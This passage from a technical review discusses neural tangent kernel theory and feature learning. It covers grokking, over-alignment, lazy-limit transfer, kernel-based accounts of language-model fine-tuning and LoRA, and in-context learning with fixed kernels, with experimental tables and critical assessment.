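Göring, London and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Feature Learning from Generalization in Neural Networks*, tested whether the kernel changes more when networks train on true labels than on shuffled ones, as it should if a large change is what makes networks generalise. They used a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 and fully connected networks on staircase functions, and measured the change as one minus the similarity between the initial and final empirical NTKs.

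On CIFAR-10, the measure did not distinguish true labels from shuffled ones. On staircase functions, the kernel changed more for true labels when there were about 3,000 examples or more. This difference disappeared when the researchers multiplied the network's output by 100, which makes training lazier, although test error hardly changed.

Two other kinds of measure did little better. One counts how many modes of the last hidden layer's kernel account for 95% of the network's output, and it gave similar results for true and shuffled labels on both kinds of task. The other measures how far each feature has a dimension of the hidden layer to itself. With 20,000 staircase examples, it showed a distinctive pattern for true labels in the first layer, but the pattern faded in deeper layers, and measures of this kind varied with the output multiplier. The measures largely missed the difference between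 true and shuffled labels in that experiment, although the test losses were 0.0000002 and 6.4 respectively.

Göring and colleagues conclude that existing definitions of feature learning capture its strength but not the quality of the features. To measure quality, they subtract the network's test error from that of its NTK. The network had much lower test error than its kernel from about 1,000 examples on staircase functions, but the two stayed close up to about 10,000 on CIFAR-10. This gap is a sensible measure of the benefit of feature learning, but it cannot explain why the network's test error differs from the kernel's, because it is that difference.

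The experiment does not rule out alignment as an explanation. A comparison of the initial and final kernels ignores the labels, so it is unlikely to distinguish useful changes from useless ones. It also does not measure alignment between the kernel and the true target on new inputs. Göring and colleagues note that the alignment of the empirical NTK with the target predicts well how the network compares with its kernel.

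### Over-alignment

Feature learning can also be too strong. In *Over-Alignment vs Over-Fitting*, Yeom, Ha and Lee (2026) multiplied the outputs of image classifiers by a factor α and divided the learning rate by α. A smaller α makes the features change more. They trained VGG19 and three sizes of ResNet on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 until training accuracy exceeded 99%, with three random starts for each setting.

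Test accuracy was highest at an intermediate α for every network. On CIFAR-100, one network's accuracy rose from 53.57% at the usual α = 1 to 59.76% at α = 1/16, then fell at smaller values. Both figures are the best test accuracies over a range of learning rates, so picking the best results may account for a little of the six-point gain. On artificial images of dogs, choosing the best α mattered more when the images varied in more independent ways.

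To explain the optimum, Yeom and colleagues analysed a two-layer ReLU network that separates two normally distributed classes. If the initial weights are small, the hidden units for each class turn towards the mean of its training examples before the loss falls much, as in silent alignment. The smaller the initial weights, the closer the units get to this mean, which differs from the true centre of the class because the sample is finite.

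Suppose the classes are centred at s and −s, where s is a unit vector in 100 dimensions, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5 in every direction. The mean of 100 examples from one class then points about 27° away from s. A classifier that follows this mean exactly misclassifies 3.7% of new examples, compared with 2.3% for the best possible classifier. Yeom and colleagues call this kind of loss of accuracy over-alignment. With larger initial weights, the units can point elsewhere, possibly closer to s, but they can also fit noise. With enough data, the sample mean approaches the true centre, and the smallest initial weights work best.

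The theory is much narrower than the experiments. It gives only an upper bound on the error, and it assumes that the inner product of any two training examples is positive if they belong to the same class and negative otherwise. Neither CIFAR-100 nor the example above meets that condition. Still, the bound suggests that the best α falls at least as fast as 1/(n²m), and the measured optimum in five-layer convolutional networks followed this scaling closely. This is better evidence for the theory than the existence of an optimum, which many explanations could account for.

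### Grokking

In 2022, Power and co-authors reported that small networks trained on modular arithmetic could fit their training data long before they predicted new examples correctly. They called this delayed generalisation grokking. In *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics* (2023), Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues attribute the delay to a kernel that stays fixed at first and changes later.

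Their main example is a network with one hidden layer,

f(x) = (α/m) Σσ(wᵢ·x), where σ(z) = z + εz²/2,

and a quadratic target, (β·x)²/2. The inputs are normally distributed with variance 1/d in each direction. At the start, the kernel of a wide network is proportional to

x·x′ + ε²(x·x′)².

The kernel's eigenvalue is 1/d for linear functions and 2ε²/d² for quadratic functions other than the squared length of x. The kernel therefore learns linear functions first, although the target has no linear part.

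Suppose d = 100, ε = 0.5 and n = 1,000. The kernel has about 5,000 quadratic modes, enough to fit all the training labels, but 1,000 examples are too few to identify the modes that matter for the target. By the formula for test error, kernel regression would leave about 90% of the target's variance unexplained. It needs on the order of d² examples, far more than a network that turns its weights towards β. If the network turns them late, it first comes close to the kernel's poor solution, with a low training error, and only later predicts well on new data.

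Kumar and colleagues give three conditions for grokking. The initial kernel must align poorly with the target, training must start in the lazy regime, and the dataset must be large enough for a feature-learning network to generalise but not so large that training and test error fall together. In their example, increasing α lengthened the delay in generalisation, and a small enough α removed it. In the limit of infinite α, the network never leaves the kernel solution. Changing α also controlled grokking on MNIST, in networks trained to imitate other networks, and in a one-layer transformer for modular addition. The transformer result is the strongest evidence for their explanation, because researchers had studied grokking in that model before anyone proposed it.

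Earlier explanations of grokking centred on the size of the weights. Liu and co-authors found that large initial weights produce grokking, and Varma and co-authors argued that weight decay gradually favours a general solution over a memorised one because the general one needs smaller weights. But Kumar and colleagues trained a two-layer network on modular arithmetic without weight decay and saw it grok while its weights grew. They also observed grokking under plain gradient descent, which counts against Thilak and co-authors' proposal that adaptive optimisers cause it. Kumar and colleagues argue that large initial weights matter because they make training lazy, as does scaling up the output or shrinking the labels.

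These counterexamples show that grokking does not require shrinking weights, but weight decay may still cause it in many cases. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) combines the two accounts. Training converges quickly to the lazy solution, then drifts slowly among the solutions that fit the data, towards one typical of the rich regime. Weight decay can drive this drift because, once the training error is close to zero, a weak penalty is almost the only thing still moving the weights. A weaker penalty therefore means a longer delay. Without weight decay, the transition tends to be later and less sharp. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) still describes the causal link between weight size and delayed generalisation as unclear.

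If lazy training causes the delay, starting in the rich regime can prevent it. *Position* (2025), a paper on simplified linear models, treats grokking as the result of a poor initialisation and lists corrections such as smaller initial weights, a smaller output multiplier or larger targets. In Yeom and colleagues' experiments, however, making the multiplier too small lowered the final accuracy.

Leaving the lazy regime can also make predictions worse. Lyu and co-authors described "misgrokking", in which a network predicts well early in training and badly later, after its training error is already low. One would expect this if the initial kernel suits the task better than the features that replace it. That is true of the tasks that Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues built from the kernel's eigenfunctions and of Petrini and colleagues' very smooth targets, so both would be good places to look for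 misgrokking.

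## Pretraining, fine-tuning and in-context learning, 2020–2026

Developers of language models first pretrain a network on a large body of text, usually to predict missing or following words. They then fine-tune it by training it further on a smaller dataset for a particular task. A pretrained model can also learn a task from examples in its prompt without any change to its parameters, an ability called in-context learning. A fixed kernel may describe fine-tuning well if it is computed from the pretrained network, but one computed at random initialisation reflects nothing the network learns in pretraining.

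### Pretraining in the lazy limit

Yang and Hu (2020), in *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks*, show why a lazy network gains no new representation from pretraining. A pretrained network is commonly reused by replacing its last layer and training the new one on the outputs of the last hidden layer. The result depends on those outputs only through their inner products, averaged over the layer's units. In the lazy limit these averages keep their initial values, so the new layer performs exactly as it would on top of a random network. Yang and Hu also prove that pretraining still gives no benefit if the whole network is fine-tuned after its last layer is replaced.

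Their word-embedding test used Word2Vec, an early method of pretraining on text. A network with one linear hidden layer receives the average of the words around a gap and learns to tell the missing word from random ones. The hidden signals for a word then serve as its embedding. The test asks for analogies, such as the word that is to "queen" as "man" is to "woman", which should be "king". The first step is to subtract the embedding of "woman" from that of "man" and add that of "queen". The answer is the word whose embedding has the largest inner product with the result. The table gives the percentage of correct answers after pretraining on two extracts from Wikipedia.

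| Network | text8 | fil9 (larger) |
|---|---|---|
| 256 hidden units | 41.58 | 54.24 |
| 1,024 hidden units | 42.56 | 55.69 |
| Infinite width, maximal update | 43.31 | 56.45 |
| Infinite width, NTK | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The NTK's zero scores follow from theory alone, because each NTK answer is a random choice, from about 71,000 words in the case of text8. More informatively, finite networks improved with width and approached the maximal-update limit, in which the hidden layer keeps learning.

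The proof does not apply if the pretrained last layer is kept, but the lazy limit also did badly in a test that kept it. The task was to recognise five unfamiliar handwritten characters after one example of each, and pretraining optimised the parameters to adapt quickly to such tasks. A linear network with only eight hidden units reached 64.5% accuracy, compared with 41.7% for the infinite-width kernel and 20% for guessing.

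### What a better starting point can do

*NTK/GP Models of Neural Nets Can't Learn Features*, a forum post based largely on Yang and Hu's paper, argues that NTK models cannot do transfer learning at all. A unit that detects cars, for example, would already have to exist in the randomly initialised network. One commenter, johnswentworth, replied that pretraining still moves the starting point, which can shorten training and affects which of the many exact fits the network reaches. The post's author accepted this but called it the least transfer possible, because a feature shared by both tasks, such as eyes, must relate to the output in the same way in each.

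The fixed-kernel solution supports both of them. If pretraining has taught the network a function g and the last layer stays in place, fine-tuning on new labels y gives

f(x) = g(x) + K(x,X)K(X,X)⁻¹(y − g(X)).

The network keeps g and performs kernel regression on the difference between the new target and g. This difference therefore replaces the new target in the formula for test error.

We train the earlier kernel, which has 10 strong modes and 1,000 weak ones, on 20 examples. We assume that the old and new targets each have a total power of 1, all in the weak modes, and that pretraining learned the old target perfectly. Without pretraining, the test error on the new target is 1.70.

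| Correlation between old and new targets | Power of their difference | Test error after pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.34 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.70 |
| 0 | 2 | 3.40 |
| −1 | 4 | 6.8 |

Pretraining helps here only if the correlation is above 0.5. If the new task is the old one with its labels reversed, pretraining quadruples the error. A network that had learned useful features could handle the reversal easily, because a new last layer would only have to change the sign. The commenter is right that a lazy network can transfer something, but it transfers the function it learned on the old task, not a way of representing inputs.

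### Fine-tuning with the pretrained kernel

Ordinary pretraining changes a network's features, so the pretrained network's empirical NTK differs from a random network's. If fine-tuning changes the parameters only slightly, this kernel stays nearly constant, and fine-tuning amounts to kernel regression with the pretrained network's NTK. That would explain how developers can tune billions of parameters on a few dozen examples. The number of parameters does not appear in the formula for test error, and a few examples are enough if pretraining has aligned the kernel's top modes with the task.

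Small movements are also plausible because a good pretrained model may already come close to solving the new task, and by Chizat and colleagues' criterion, training becomes lazier as the initial error shrinks. In *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2022) prove a theorem based on this idea. They assume that a pretrained model's error on the task before fine-tuning falls with width and vanishes at infinite width. Under this assumption and some further conditions, the network stays close to its linearisation and its gradients stay fixed during fine-tuning.

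The assumption requires a prompt that makes the task resemble pretraining. To classify a film review, Malladi and colleagues add "It was" and a blank, then compare the model's scores for "great" and "terrible" there. For news topics, the prompt is "This article is about", a blank and "news". A newly added output layer would not satisfy the assumption, because it starts with a large error however wide the network is.

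They tested the theory on RoBERTa-base, a model pretrained to fill in blanks, using 14 classification tasks with 16 or 64 training examples per class. The table compares fine-tuning by stochastic gradient descent with the pretrained model's empirical NTK. The figures are percentage accuracies averaged over five training sets, except for MRPC and QQP, which use the F1 score, a combination of precision and recall.

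| Task | Fine-tuning, 16 | Kernel, 16 | Fine-tuning, 64 | Kernel, 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (sentiment) | 89.0 | 88.3 | 89.7 | 89.2 |
| SST-5 (sentiment, five classes) | 44.6 | 43.6 | 45.8 | 46.0 |
| MR (sentiment) | 83.2 | 84.7 | 85.6 | 86.4 |
| CR (sentiment) | 93.3 | 93.2 | 94.3 | 93.7 |
| MPQA (polarity of opinions) | 83.3 | 76.4 | 84.8 | 81.2 |
| Subj (subjective or objective) | 88.5 | 88.6 | 92.9 | 91.4 |
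| TREC (type of question) | 80.3 | 56.0 | 93.2 | 77.8 |
| AG News (topic) | 84.2 | 82.1 | 86.8 | 85.6 |
| MNLI (inference) | 59.2 | 53.0 | 68.7 | 60.4 |
| SNLI (inference) | 65.7 | 57.8 | 77.3 | 65.5 |
| QNLI (inference) | 62.1 | 60.1 | 72.8 | 67.3 |
| RTE (inference) | 60.0 | 60.0 | 68.9 | 66.5 |
| MRPC (paraphrase) | 73.9 | 73.4 | 82.8 | 79.2 |
| QQP (paraphrase) | 62.1 | 58.2 | 69.2 | 66.4 |

With 16 examples per class, the kernel came within about two points of fine-tuning, or beat it, on nine of the 14 tasks. Without a prompt, the gap reached 16 points on tasks where it was about 3 points with one. More data often favoured fine-tuning, and on five of the six sentence-pair tasks (the last six rows) the gap was wider with 64 examples per class than with 16.

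Similar accuracy does not prove that fine-tuning follows the kernel, so Malladi and colleagues also checked the two properties in their theorem. They counted a network as close to its linearisation if the linearised model achieved at least half of the improvement from fine-tuning. They counted its features as fixed if the average relative change in the kernel's entries was below 2, which allows the entries to double. By these standards, eight tasks consistently showed kernel behaviour. They chose the thresholds by hand and advise readers to look at the underlying measurements.

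They blame unsuitable prompts for the failures. The TREC prompt adds only a blank and a colon to the question, and the MNLI and SNLI prompts can produce ungrammatical sentences when "Maybe" fills the blank. But the inference tasks do not fully fit the theory, because a small initial error was not a reliable sign that the kernel would work. The kernel did poorly on MNLI and SNLI, where the pretrained model was already much better than chance, and fairly well on QNLI and RTE, where the model started near chance.

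The kernel view also suggests why LoRA works. LoRA keeps each pretrained weight matrix W fixed and trains a correction BA, where B has only k columns and A only k rows. For a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix and k = 8, it trains 16,000 numbers instead of a million. At the start B is random and A is zero, so only A has a non-zero gradient, which is Bᵀ times the gradient for W. Random projections like this roughly preserve inner products between gradients if k is large enough, so the kernel hardly changes. Malladi and colleagues found that LoRA and full fine-tuning had similar accuracy on several tasks. The explanation applies only where full fine-tuning behaves like a kernel method.

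In their 2026 review, Simon and colleagues write that language models appear to be nearly linearised during fine-tuning, citing Malladi and colleagues' study and a 2025 paper by Ren and Sutherland. Their claim is broader than the results of Malladi and colleagues support. Those fine-tuning experiments used one fairly small model and only classification tasks, and six of the 14 tasks did not consistently show kernel behaviour. The theory predicts that wider models behave more like kernels, but experiments on a single model cannot test this.

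### In-context learning with a fixed kernel

In-context learning leaves the parameters unchanged, so the argument against transfer in the lazy limit does not apply to it. The whole prompt, including the examples, is a single input, and the model must learn a function from prompts to answers. *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (Turnbull and Simon, 2026) shows that a fixed kernel can learn such a function, at least for linear regression.

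They use a problem that Raventós and co-authors introduced in 2023. A task is a vector β in d dimensions, and the training data contain T tasks drawn from a normal distribution. Each prompt contains r examples (xᵢ, yᵢ) followed by a new input x, where yᵢ is β·xᵢ plus noise of variance σ². The model has to predict β·x without being given β. Each prompt counts as one training example, so n is the number of prompts.

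A memorising predictor averages the T training tasks, weighting each by exp(−Σ(yᵢ − β·xᵢ)²/2σ²), which measures how well the task fits the examples in the prompt. A generalising predictor uses ridge regression on those examples, which works for any β. The memorising predictor has the lowest possible error on the training tasks, so it is puzzling that trained models often handle new tasks.

Turnbull and Simon's explanation is that kernels learn low-degree polynomials first. The linear part of the memorising predictor applies the average training task to x. If that average is zero, the most important cubic part is

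d/(r + d + 1) × (Σyᵢxᵢ)·x.

This is cubic because each term multiplies yᵢ, xᵢ and x. It approximates the generalising predictor because Σyᵢxᵢ points roughly along β. Suppose d = 1 and the prompt's examples are (1, 2), (−1, −2) and (1, 2), which lie on a line of slope 2. The sum is 6 and the factor in front is 1/5, so the predicted slope is 1.2. On average, the cubic part recovers a fraction r/(r + d + 1) of β, which is 60% here and 96% for 96 examples in three dimensions.

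The higher-degree parts depend on skewness and other ways the T training tasks differ from a normal distribution. They mostly pull predictions towards the training tasks. As n grows, a kernel should therefore first predict from the average task, then generalise to new tasks, and finally memorise the training tasks. On this account, a model that generalises has underfitted the memorising predictor.

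Kernel regression on up to 50,000 prompts matched the predicted errors but did not reach the memorising stage. To get further, Turnbull and Simon trained a random-feature network, whose hidden layer stays fixed. With d = 4 and r = 5, its error on new tasks fell below that of the memorising predictor between 10⁵ and 10⁶ prompts, and rose again after about 10⁷. In another experiment, they used only four training tasks, placed at the corners of a regular tetrahedron so that their average was zero and their variance was equal in every direction. The network generalised almost perfectly and had not begun to memorise after 10⁹ prompts. Generalisation therefore depends on how the training tasks are distributed, and does not always require many of them.

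They also tested whether the theory applies to transformers, which do learn features. They trained 12-layer transformers on 256 tasks and varied only their distribution, mainly its fourth cumulant, which measures how heavy the tails are compared with a normal distribution. All the models first approached the generalising predictor. Models with ordinary random tasks then began to memorise, and reducing the fourth cumulant to 30% of its usual size delayed this. With a fourth cumulant of zero, the model kept generalising throughout training. This is good evidence for the theory, because the number of tasks was the same each time.

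The kernel results are less general than the paper's title suggests. Most of the experiments used a kernel designed for the problem, with linear dependence on x built in and unnecessary even-degree terms removed. Turnbull and Simon expect standard kernels to behave the same way with enough data, but they confirmed only the predicted modes for several of them, not the full course of learning. They also made the task easier in the main kernel experiment by rescaling the inputs in each prompt so that Σyᵢxᵢ was proportional to β apart from noise. They acknowledge that feature learning makes in-context learning more efficient. Their result shows that feature learning is unnecessary in one simple setting, but it does not show that language models do without it.

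### Beyond short fine-tuning and linear tasks

Language models usually train with Adam, an optimiser that adjusts each parameter's step using its past gradients. Early in fine-tuning, when the learning rate is small, Adam moves every parameter by about the same distance, and only the direction depends on the gradient. For this stage, Malladi and colleagues derive the kernel

K(x, x′) = ∇f(x)·sign(∇f(x′)),

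where "sign" replaces each entry of the gradient with +1 or −1. On most tasks, its accuracy was close to that of a symmetric version that takes the sign of both gradients. Later in training, each step depends on the whole history of gradients. Malladi and colleagues cite a 2023 result by Littwin and Yang that no kernel can describe Adam in general when batches are large. This limits the kernel account of long fine-tuning runs as well as pretraining.

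Bordelon and colleagues' text-predicting transformer scaled better than it would have under lazy training, which is also direct evidence against the initial kernel as an explanation of pretraining. Malladi and colleagues' experiments do not cover fine-tuning a model to write text, or reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores for its own outputs. Turnbull and Simon leave nonlinear tasks and the effects of natural language on in-context learning to future work.
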